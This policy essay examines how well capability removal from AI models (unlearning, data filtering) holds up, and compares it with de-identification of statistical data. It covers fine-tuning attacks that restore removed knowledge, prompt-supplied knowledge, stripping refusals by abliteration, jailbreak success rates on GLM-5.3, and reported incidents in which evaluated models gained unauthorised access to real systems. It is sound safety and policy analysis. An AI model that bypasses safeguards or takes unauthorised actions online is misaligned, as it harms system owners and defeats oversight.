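At the Jarvislabs price, each step costs about 1.6 cents. A tester would want to try several learning rates and rescalings of the weights, because Rosati and colleagues showed that these can greatly change how many steps an attack takes. Trying 40 settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for each attack in TamperBench, would cost about $6,200 if every run lasted 10,000 steps. For a million dollars, the bottom of the range Wallace and colleagues assumed, an attacker could make about 6,400 such runs, or fewer on a much larger model.

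O'Brien and colleagues call their filtered models' resistance "state-of-the-art", meaning better than that of the other defences they knew of. This comparison doesn't measure whether the resistance is enough to stop anyone, and the whole attack cost less than many people spend on a phone. They also write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", reasoning that anyone who can run 100 steps already has the equipment, software and skill to run thousands more.

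O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training data to be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP paper reports spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, and they infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. If so, the data would cost more than 25 times as much as the computing, even at the highest rental price in the table, and a budget that counts only processor-hours would omit most of the expense. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into such data affects an attack's success. The cost would also be lower if someone had already published a suitable dataset.

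### Supplying the missing knowledge

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that an attacker can restore the removed knowledge through the prompt, without putting it back into the weights. The paper calls this ununlearning and says that it works even on a model that never trained on the material.

They give the example of a model that has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes, including recognising zebras, so a user can tell it that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and it can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the concepts in the definition, which would make the model worse at recognising zebras. Similarly,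 a model that knows enough chemistry to help with school essays may be able to work out things that its developer tried to remove.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs, and they expect this filtering to have its own limits. With an open-weight model, the filter would have to be part of the weights.

*UnUnlearning* contains no experiment, but O'Brien and colleagues later tested the idea. They gave an AI model the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had it write a multiple-choice question about each. They wanted questions that experts could answer and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They then tested their own models on the questions both without the abstract ("closed-book") and with it ("open-book").

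The filtered models did well on the open-book test because they could still read the facts that filtering had kept out of their weights. Those that also had circuit breaking often failed even when given the answer. Circuit breaking thus acts as a form of filtering inside the weights, which would be a problem for someone working on vaccines who wanted a summary of a paper. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences they tested, including circuit breaking, still worked.

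This resembles a linkage attack on a de-identified file, or what the ICO calls the mosaic or jigsaw effect. In both cases, the owner controls only one piece and cannot test it against every other piece that exists or will exist.

But the outside material contributes much more in the open-book test than in re-identification. Latanya Sweeney needed both the public records and the medical file to identify the governor of Massachusetts. In the open-book test, the abstract contains the whole answer, and the model only has to find it.

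O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue, in reply to this kind of attack, that the model offers only limited additional help if a user can search for the hazardous text, because the user could read it without the model. This reply is convincing for their own questions, which they designed to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. It is less convincing when the user needs to combine many papers, understand specialised language or find out why an experiment has failed. The tiger example is closer to those cases, because the user supplies a definition and the model does the reasoning.

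OpenAI's study gives some evidence that outside material can help with harder tasks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the refusals and giving the model a web browser. In cybersecurity, browsing helped the model make progress only 4 per cent of the time. The researchers did not measure how well a person would have done with the same browser and no model, which is the comparison O'Brien and colleagues' reply calls for. A reviewer should therefore give the same documents to people with and without the altered model to measure how much the model adds.

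### Differential privacy and failed attacks

Some data owners can offer more than a record of failed attacks. With differential privacy, they add randomness to what they release, in a way that limits how much it can reveal about any one person. Let A be the procedure that turns a dataset into a release. It is ε-differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]$$

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's record, and for every set S of possible releases. Here ε is a limit on privacy loss, and has nothing to do with the ε in Proud and Fram's definition of removal. When ε is close to 0, e^ε is close to 1, so changing one person's record hardly affects the chance of any particular release.

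Suppose a clinic asks 10,000 people whether they have epilepsy. Before answering, each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. People with epilepsy then say yes 75 per cent of the time, and everyone else says yes 25 per cent of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

If an intruder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a neighbour has epilepsy, the odds are 1 to 9. A yes from the neighbour raises them to 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance. The published answer can't raise the odds any further, whatever other lists the intruder has and however capable future AI agents become. The clinic can still estimate how common epilepsy is. If 3,000 people say yes, about 10 per cent of everyone who answered have it, give or take a percentage point.

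The randomness that protects privacy also makes the results less accurate, and the privacy losses add up each time people answer. If people answered twice with new coin tosses, the odds could rise ninefold. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the group as a whole, such as the 10 per cent rate.

Differential privacy would not be much use for removing a capability, because a hazardous subject is spread over many documents. A training procedure that limits the influence of one document to a factor of e^ε limits the influence of k documents only to e^(kε). The WMDP-Bio forget set contains 24,453 documents, so even with ε at 0.01, the limit would be about e²⁴⁵, which is too large to have any practical effect.

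A different guarantee does exist for deleting training data. Under the formal definition that Shumailov and colleagues cite, the unlearned model must be statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set, which a developer can achieve by retraining. But this guarantee covers what the model learned from those documents without limiting what the model can do. The user who redefines "tiger" can defeat a model that meets it perfectly, and Rosati and colleagues' theorem shows that even when a model lacks the information, an attacker is not guaranteed to need any minimum number of steps.

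Developers' only evidence that they have removed a capability is that attempts to recover it have failed. Suppose a tester makes 40 attempts and they all fail. Later attackers who chose their methods at random from the same pool could still plausibly succeed as often as 7 per cent of the time, because at that rate 40 failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Another 40 attempts would then have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one success. Real attackers can also learn from the published tests and use methods that did not exist when the tester began.

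The ICO handles the same uncertainty about data by requiring organisations to keep their assessments under review. They should reassess the risk when new attacks appear, when someone publishes data that an intruder could link to theirs, and before they give access to new recipients. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that released statistics about a programme for three years and refused to release them in the fourth. By then, the programme had fewer participants and the press had written about it, so identification had become likely. A developer can also repeat its tests and decide not to release the next model, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

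## Whether the altered model still represents the deployed one

Outsiders who study an altered model often want to learn about the system that the public uses, but their findings may not hold for that system. The alteration removes a capability and may change other behaviour too. The deployed system also has instructions, filters and monitoring that do not come with the weights. Statistical agencies have the same problem with protected data, and thousands of researchers have used census files in which the protection had distorted people's ages.

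### The missing women of 65

The US Census Bureau publishes tables based on much or most of its data, and separate files of individual records that it has sampled and altered to protect people's privacy. *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* (Alexander, Davern and Stevenson, 2010) compares the two. For every age up to 64, population estimates from the public file of the 2000 census were within 1.5 per cent of the published counts. But the file's estimate for women aged 65 was 895,052, about 17 per cent below the published count of 1,079,328.

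The file also had too many women in their early 70s and 80s, and too many men of 65. Alexander and colleagues think the protection had probably given many people the wrong age or sex. The errors made 65-year-olds look less likely to be in the labour force than they were, and women in their 70s more likely. In a 2006 survey file with the same fault, too few of the women still listed as 65 were married. Someone studying retirement could therefore have reached a false conclusion, even though the file was accurate for younger people.

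Users can see when an agency has grouped ages into bands, but they had little chance of noticing these errors because a wrong age looks like any other. Alexander and colleagues could measure the errors because the Bureau had published tables from the fuller data. For another survey without such tables, they had to judge whether the public data were plausible. The ratio of men to women should fall with age because men die earlier, but in the public files it rose at 65.

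The Bureau acknowledged that its protection had caused the errors in the census file, but would not say which technique had gone wrong because that might help intruders. Under differential privacy, by contrast, an agency can publish how it adds noise without weakening the protection. The Bureau at first refused to issue a corrected file for a similar reason. Revised 1 per cent samples eventually replaced the faulty ones, and IPUMS's *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* notes that almost all the ages of 65 and over had changed.

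Damage to an altered model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects can be just as hard for its users to notice.

### How a validation server works

Some agencies let researchers check their results against the real records without seeing them. The Census Bureau does this for a dataset that links a survey of income to tax and benefit records, which is too revealing to publish. Instead it shares synthetic data, meaning invented records drawn from a statistical model of the real ones. Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* describes the procedure:

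1. An approved researcher downloads the synthetic files and writes a program to analyse them.
2. Once the program runs without errors, the researcher sends it to the Bureau with the results.
3. Staff run the same program on the confidential records.
4. They check that the new results do not reveal anything about individuals, and email them to the researcher.

This can take as little as seven business days. The Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the synthetic files until it has validated the results. A verification server is more restrictive and returns only a measure of how closely the two sets of results agree.

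To measure how much the checking matters, two of the Bureau's own economists ran many analyses of earnings on both the real and the synthetic data (Stanley and Totty, 2024, *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?*). The median difference in results was 8 per cent for simple descriptive statistics and 24 per cent for regressions, which estimate how one variable changes with others. The direction of a relationship matched 79 per cent of the time, and the statistical conclusion matched 63 per cent of the time. When the conclusions differed, it was nearly always because a relationship that was statistically significant in the real data was not significant in the synthetic data.

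Some kinds of analysis did worse with the synthetic data, for reasons that also apply to AI models. The Bureau modeled how much people earned each year but not how their earnings changed, so studies that followed the same people over time were less accurate. Analyses of relationships with outside data that the Bureau had left out of its model were also less accurate. The synthetic data best preserved what the Bureau had set out to preserve, and a developer makes the same choice about what to preserve when selecting a retain set. Stanley and Totty tested only one dataset, and they expect newer methods to do better.

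### What an altered model can show

Whether a finding carries over to the deployed system depends on both the alteration and the research question. The table gives a rough judgement for each of five kinds of research, based on uneven evidence, much of it from small models.

| Research | Likely to carry over | Unlikely to carry over | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audits | Audits of other subjects, after removal of narrow technical facts | Audits that touch the removed subject; any audit after filtering of toxic text or removal that affects groups unequally | Indirect |
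| Internal mechanisms | Early layers, and models with small edits | Mechanisms for the removed subject; models with large edits across many layers | Direct, but mostly about unlearning |
| Safeguard tests | Refusals on other subjects, if both versions had the same refusal training | Refusals on the removed subject; filters and monitoring outside the weights | Partly indirect |
| Deception tests | Questions on retained subjects after an edit such as RMU | Questions on the removed subject; any test after filtering of text about AI | One benchmark and one filtering study |
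| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Hazards far from the removed subject | The removed capability and its neighbours | Follows from the removal itself |

The evidence on bias comes from other kinds of removal. In *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, Orsingher, De Min and colleagues (2026) studied deleting personal data from models that process images and text. They found that when requests to forget are spread unevenly over groups of people, the altered model can become biased unless the method corrects for it. Removing facts about viruses seems less likely to have this effect, but general knowledge scores cannot rule it out because they do not measure bias.

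Filtering toxic text can be more misleading. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports experiments that mixed ordinary web text with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. In these experiments, models trained on more 4chan posts were more toxic at first but formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity. When the researchers used that representation to steer the models away from toxic answers, these models became less toxic than those trained on cleaner text. An auditor who had only the filtered version could therefore overestimate or underestimate the deployed model's toxicity, depending on what the company did after the original training.

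### Internal mechanisms

Researchers who study which activations and weights produce a model's behaviour may prefer a lightly edited model, because most of it still matches the deployed one. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) suggests that small edits can change a model's answers while leaving its internal representations largely recoverable, whereas large changes spread over many layers alter them permanently. But small edits are also the easiest to undo, so a developer may have to choose between an altered model that is good for this research and one that is safe to publish.

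The effects also differ by layer. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares the activations of image models before unlearning, after unlearning, and after retraining without the unwanted data. The early layers stayed very similar, while the later ones changed more. Even when unlearning worked, the unlearned models were not necessarily more similar to the retrained model than the original was. A mechanism found in an unlearned model may therefore exist in neither the deployed model nor a model that never saw the data. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning also leaves detectable traces in the activations and outputs of language models. A researcher could mistake such a trace for an ordinary feature.

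A filtered model is a separate training run, so a researcher who finds a concept in particular neurons cannot expect to find it in the same neurons of the deployed model. Broader findings may still apply. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, simple classifiers could distinguish medical text from other text using the activations of models trained on data with medical content filtered out. The classifiers did only slightly worse on these models than on unfiltered ones, and the difference was smaller for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models partly to let others study how missing data changes mechanisms and behaviour.

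Developers can also look for how an altered model differs from the intact one. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, ran the same general text through the two models and trained a tool to break down both versions' activations into about 100,000 shared features. The tool estimated which features had weakened or strengthened after the edit. Another language model then described each of those features and assigned it to a subject, such as religion or chemistry.

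They tested the method on three models that had lost hazardous knowledge through RMU, the edit that scrambles activations for hazardous text. For each model, the subjects it identified matched more than 90 per cent of the time with those in which MMLU scores had changed, compared with 47 per cent for random choices. The test does not show how well the method finds damage outside MMLU's subjects. The method also needs the weights of both versions, which outsiders usually will not have. But a developer could run it and publish the list of affected subjects with the altered model, so that users would know where to be careful.

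### Safeguards and deception

Suppose a tester tries to trick an altered model into explaining how to make a virus more dangerous, and gets a useless answer. The safeguards may have worked, or the model may have complied but lacked the necessary information. The deployed model still has that information, so the tester has learned little about whether its safeguards would block the same request.

Even if the altered model clearly refuses a request, the deployed model may not. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that filtering makes refusal training easier, because the model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, a filtered model's refusals could make the deployed model's look more reliable than they are. Hardening a model against fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, as with the TAR model that complied with more harmful requests than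 the intact one. Refusals on a subject unrelated to the removed capability, such as fraud, are a better basis for comparison. Filters that run on the company's computers still need to be tested there.

Deception is harder to test because a false statement is deceptive only if the model has some access to the truth, and unlearning can make a model produce false statements without that access. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked models about subjects they were supposed to have forgotten. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, a model edited with RMU invented a description of the drug, and one edited with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. Gu and colleagues count invention as dishonest, which is reasonable if the concern is misleading users, but an edited model's invention is not evidence that the deployed model deceives anyone.

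The intact model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty on 1.9 per cent of the hazardous biology questions, which is unsurprising because it could answer many of them correctly. The RMU model had lost most of that knowledge, yet it declined or expressed uncertainty on only 1.4 per cent. When Gu and colleagues asked the questions again, the RMU model declined both times on 0.2 per cent of them.

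A damaged model can also appear to be honestly admitting ignorance. Models edited with gradient ascent often chose "I don't know" when it was the fifth option in a multiple-choice question, but they chose the fifth option about as often when the researchers replaced it with a remark about the weather in California. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models chose each of these answers only about as often as chance would predict.

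The altered models represent the deployed ones better on subjects they were meant to keep. The table shows two of Gu and colleagues' measures. Self-agreement is how often a model endorses its own answer when asked to check it. Resistance is how often it answers correctly despite misleading examples in the prompt.

| Version | Self-agreement | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.9 | 53.4 |
| RMU | 89.6 | 51.6 |
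| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 83.0 | 67.5 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 91.0 | 71.4 |

RMU alone changed both scores by less than two points. ReVa, the researchers' own method for making an unlearned model indicate when it lacks the removed knowledge, raised resistance by 18 points over the intact model. That may be an improvement for users, but anyone who used the score to estimate the deployed model's resistance would greatly overestimate it.

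How well the altered model represents the deployed one also depends on what the developer counts as hazardous. Some developers might want to remove text about AI systems that deceive people or escape control. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a model trained on data filtered this way, and notes that the model had probably never learned the considerations behind deceptive behaviour. Tests of such a model would provide little evidence about a deployed model trained on the usual amount of such text.

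### Evaluators with fewer restrictions

Dangerous-capability evaluations are the clearest case in which an altered model cannot replace the intact one, since they measure the capabilities the developer has removed. The deployed system is not ideal either, because if its filters block a request, the evaluator does not find out what the model could have done without them. Evaluators therefore often get a version with fewer restrictions than the public one.

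According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company's generally released models come with classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malicious software. Cyber evaluators and some early partners get versions with these safeguards reduced, so that they can measure the models' cyber capabilities accurately or do defensive work.

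The same document shows why this access is risky. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although the prompt told the model it was not. In a separate incident, reported on 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

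Anthropic blames the incidents partly on the models' behaviour, but also says that in the July cases it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Critics of the Five Safes describe a similar weakness, a house of cards in which one failed control brings down the others. The company now asks evaluators to run these tests by default in an isolated environment without internet access, to check the isolation beforehand, and to monitor each run so they can stop it. Evaluators should also tell the model what it must not do, rather than make claims about the environment that could be false.

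European rules take a similar approach. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations and gradients, and the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only version that has not been trained to refuse. Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find any such evaluators after a proper search.

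The code requires companies to test more than the least restricted version of a model. They must also test the model with the tools it is likely to have when deployed, and find out whether its safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. They must show that the results apply outside the test, for instance by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. The European Commission says this chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. It covers evaluators whom those companies appoint, so most university researchers would not gain access through it.

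### A study in two steps

These researchers could still use an altered model the way economists use synthetic data. They would develop their methods on the altered model and then have someone run the finished study on the intact model in a controlled setting.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot gives worse medical answers to people who write imperfect English. The developer has published an altered version of the model that lacks specialist knowledge of viruses. The team writes 1,000 questions about infectious disease and 1,000 about other medicine, each once in standard English and once with a learner's mistakes. It also writes a program that checks whether each answer is complete.

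In the first step, the team tries everything out on the altered model. It discovers that the program marks short answers as incomplete even when they are correct, and fixes this. It then settles the questions, the program and the comparisons it will make, and sends them to the developer. In the second step, the developer's staff run the study unchanged on the intact model, and again on the deployed system with its usual instructions and filters. They return the counts but not the answers, some of which might contain hazardous details. These are the percentages of complete answers, with invented figures:

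| Version | Other medicine: standard English | Other medicine: learner's English | Infectious disease: standard English | Infectious disease: learner's English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model | 82 | 75 | 31 | 30 |
| Intact model | 83 | 76 | 84 | 70 |
| Deployed system | 82 | 75 | 78 | 58 |

For other medicine, all three versions show a gap of 7 points, so the altered model gives the same result as the deployed system. For infectious disease, the altered model's gap of 1 point is misleading, because the model lacks the knowledge to answer well in either kind of English. The gap is 14 points for the intact model and 20 for the deployed system. The extra 6 points must come from the company's instructions or filters, perhaps because a filter blocks more of the awkwardly worded questions. With 1,000 questions per group, each gap has a margin of error of about 4 points.

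The example also shows why the team should submit all its planned comparisons, including those that found nothing in the first step. If it had asked the developer to check only the gaps that looked real, it would have missed the largest one. Similarly, real relationships tended to disappear from the synthetic earnings data.

Differences between the altered and deployed models would be easier to explain if the developer had trained the model with detachable modules, because both versions would then share a core. Roland and colleagues found that such a core predicts general text almost as well with its modules off. If the filtered model were trained separately, some differences could come from chance variation in training. Researchers who study internal mechanisms would have to submit the code that trains their tools, because a tool fitted to one model's activations may not work on another's.

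The arrangement requires more trust than the Census Bureau's. A statistical office gains little from one answer about earnings rather than another, but a company might prefer not to confirm that its product serves some customers badly. An independent evaluator with access to the intact model could do the final run instead. Someone would also have to limit the number of runs, or a team could keep adjusting its questions until the counts revealed something hazardous.

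For dangerous-capability evaluations, the first step is useful for little more than finding faults in the software. Evaluators need to know whether a task is too easy or too hard for the deployed model, and they cannot learn this from an altered model that fails every task.

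## Choosing who receives which version

When capability removal is only partial, the developer has to decide who can safely have the altered model and who, if anyone, should have the intact one. Under the Five Safes, a statistical agency can make up for weak protection in the data with stricter controls on people, settings and outputs. Public weights come with none of these controls, so the removal has to provide enough protection on its own. If it doesn't, the developer must withhold the weights or share them with fewer people.

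### What de-identification changes in law

Agencies and hospitals have some legal guidance for this decision. Once a hospital has de-identified a file under either HIPAA standard, Safe Harbor or Expert Determination, HIPAA's Privacy Rule no longer covers the file, and the hospital can share or sell it without asking the patients. But handing over the code that links records back to patients counts as disclosing protected information, and if the hospital re-identifies a record, the rule covers that record again.

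HIPAA also has an intermediate category, the limited data set, which leaves out names and most other direct identifiers but can keep full dates and postcodes. A hospital can share one for research, public health or running health services, but only with recipients who sign an agreement not to identify anyone in it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Information is anonymous only if nobody could identify a person from it by means "reasonably likely" to be used, whether by the organisation that holds it or by someone else. The ICO's motivated intruder test applies the same standard in the UK. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded records are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. The rules may not cover a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people, even though they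 still cover the sender, who has the key to the codes.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied the test to AI models in an opinion of December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract those people's data from the model itself or obtain it, even by accident, by asking the model questions. Regulators should consider how the developer selected the training data, which attacks it tested, and who will have access. A model that anyone can download is harder to call anonymous than one that only a company's staff can use.

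This opinion is about what a model reveals about people, so a model could be fully anonymous and still contain a lot of information about nerve agents.

No law in force seems to offer a similar exemption to a developer who has removed hazardous capabilities. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Capability removal could support that argument, but the Act sets no standard for how much removal is enough, and the European Commission can reject the argument. A model without hazardous biology capabilities might also still pose systemic risk through its cyber capabilities. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, defines them by the computing used in training, so removing a capability afterwards does not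 take a model out of the law's scope.

Legislators could borrow the GDPR's test and ask whether anyone could restore a capability by means reasonably likely to be used. Most unlearned models would fail this test if their weights were public, since training on ten examples was enough to undo most of the effect of RMU, an unlearning method. Models trained on filtered data would have a better chance of passing, at least where the data needed to restore the capability are hard to find.

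### Judging a model by its worst version

Without a legal standard, developers have to set their own. In November 2026 Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommend judging a closed model as the company deploys it, with its filters and monitoring, and an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They assume this actor has technical expertise, private data, and money and computing power comparable to a developer's. OpenAI assumed a somewhat weaker attacker when it fine-tuned gpt-oss.

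Few people have such resources, but Concordia AI and Z.ai point out that everyone else can download what a more skilled team has unlocked.

Besides the model's capability, they would consider where people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. For example, a country whose DNA suppliers screen every order can tolerate a more capable biological model than one whose suppliers do not. Setting limits by country makes sense for a hosted service that operates in particular countries. But people in any country can download published weights, so the limit would have to be strict enough for the least prepared country.

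The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously fine-tuned versions | Public weights, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further protections | Staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, or a hosted service while the developer considers releasing the weights |
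| Red | The model crosses a red line, for instance in biology or cyber offence | Suspended or postponed |

The zones have no numerical boundaries, so two developers could put the same model in different ones. The yellow zone is the most difficult. Closed models in that zone are usually protected by identity checks, limits on requests and answers, and oversight of how customers use the model, but these protections disappear when the weights become public. A staged release from the yellow zone is therefore safe only if the model would qualify as green by the final stage. The delay gives defenders time to repair software and testers time to find problems, but it doesn't make the model less capable.

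If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, nobody can recall it. Concordia AI and Z.ai would then rely on other measures, such as action by the websites that host copies.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai presents its own model as an example of staged release. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it withheld the weights for two weeks of further safety work and, Axios reports, gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.ai, so it is not a disinterested source.

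Z.ai's protections for the model included screening requests, monitoring its work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

The weights appeared on 28 August. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), the licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service to others. This clause applies to a few very large companies and does not restrict an individual attacker. The memory requirement is more of an obstacle, since the German site KIberblick (2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has. Even so, the page with Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads by early September and 40 derivatives,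 most of them compressed copies.

A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, but never worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also assessed GLM-5.3 and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If easily unlocked versions of GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, the model does not seem to have met the framework's description of the green zone. Z.ai could reply that defenders also benefit, and Fasano and colleagues accept that they do.

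*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. After granting access, the company can still close the account if someone misuses the model.

### The case for releasing Inkling

Thinking Machines based its release of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small on a comparison with other models. It describes three kinds of test. Its own tests covered dangerous subjects, general misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and sound across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access: Scale AI tested general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and cyber capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The third kind was a fine-tuning study designed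 to bring out the worst the models could do.

In the company's own tests, both models performed much like other open-weight models, which supported its conclusion that Inkling would add little risk. The process included outsiders and fine-tuning, so it was stronger than a developer testing its own unmodified model. But the conclusion depends on which other models people could download in July 2026.

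GLM-5.3 shows how quickly that can change. In Z.ai's own comparison, it scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, and no other open-weight model scored above 40. By this reasoning, a new model that scored 50 would have added considerable risk in early August but almost none in September. Concordia AI and Z.ai share OpenAI's concern that small increases can add up over many releases, and they advise developers to review the trend. A developer who wants to prevent this buildup needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

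Neither release seems to have relied on capability removal. Z.ai used refusals and a delay, and Thinking Machines judged that its models were not capable enough to need it.

### How one success reaches everyone

The number of people who receive a model's weights matters a great deal, because any one of them who restores a removed capability can publish the restored model for everyone. The harm is more contained with de-identified data, where an intruder who identifies some of the people in a file leaves the others no worse off.

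If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of restoring the capability and publishing the result, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With p at 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 3 per cent for 30 recipients and 63 per cent for 1,000. Vetting can reduce p, but limiting the number of recipients may matter just as much, and a developer who releases the weights publicly can do neither.

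People already share models with their refusals removed in this way. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that Hugging Face was hosting more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration removes the small part of a model's internal processing that determines whether it refuses. These models show how easily people can undo refusal training and distribute the result, but they are not 6,500 cases of someone recovering a removed capability. Abliteration only removes refusals, so it would not reveal a capability that a model had really lost.

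Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. The policy is hard to apply because a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for those purposes. In early October the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyber work. Another version by the same person, said to refuse only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, stayed up, but users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

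The developer of Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but said that handing out unlocked models on a mass scale was different. His point also applies to recovering capabilities that were removed from a model. Requiring every attacker to repeat the work would exclude many of them, and hosting sites are among the few places where anyone can still enforce that requirement.

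### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer has trained two versions of a biological research model, one intact and one with hazardous virology filtered out of its training data. The developer wants to publish weights and also support vaccine research.

The developer sets two limits before testing. An attacked model may complete at most 5 percentage points more of the hazardous tasks than the best open-weight model already available, and never more than 25 per cent of them. It then has an outside team attack the models with a budget of $100,000, including money for training data, and run 1,500 tasks on each:

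| Model | Hazardous tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Best existing open-weight model, after fine-tuning, with outside papers | 18 |
| Filtered model, before attack | 9 |
| Filtered model, after fine-tuning, with outside papers | 20 |
| Intact model, as deployed | 2 |
| Intact model, after fine-tuning, with outside papers | 47 |

The deployed intact model is by far the most dangerous once someone has its weights. A developer who compared the models only before attack would wrongly conclude that it is the safest, because it refuses most requests.

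The filtered model, after attack, exceeds the existing one by 2 points. With 1,500 tasks per model, the margin of error on that difference is about 3 points, so the true difference is probably below 5. With only 200 tasks, the margin would be nearly 8 points and the developer could not have told whether the model met the first limit. At 20 per cent, it also meets the second. The developer publishes the filtered weights and keeps the intact ones, which fail both limits. The controls are as follows:

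| Control | Filtered model, public | Intact model, vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | none | staff or outside experts review each proposal |
| People | none | identity and employer checks, training, signed agreement |
| Settings | none | isolated computers without internet access, with every session logged |
| Outputs | none | staff check results before they leave |
| Model | hazardous virology filtered out | nothing removed |

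A vaccine team can now use the intact model to study how a virus escapes the immune system. The team can fine-tune the model on its own data inside the controlled setting, but cannot remove the fine-tuned weights from it.

The check on outputs can also make theft slower. At 16 bits per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.3, with 753 billion weights, takes up about 1.5 terabytes. If the system lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights would take about five months, which gives staff time to notice. A detachable virology module with 6 per cent of the model's weights, roughly the proportion in GRAM, would take only nine days to copy, so the developer would need a much lower limit.

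If the filtered model had completed 30 per cent of the tasks after being attacked, the developer could have considered a middle option of letting only approved users download it, under an agreement like the one for HIPAA's limited data set. Such agreements work fairly well for data because licensed researchers mostly break rules by accident. They are riskier for weights because one careless recipient could expose the model to everyone. A hosted service where customers can fine-tune the filtered model without receiving the weights would be safer, though less useful to a hospital that cannot send its data elsewhere.

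The developer would have to repeat the tests for its next model, against the same 25 per cent ceiling. If outsiders find a better attack on the published model in the meantime, the developer can warn hosting sites and DNA suppliers, but it cannot add controls to copies that people already have.

### Objections from both sides

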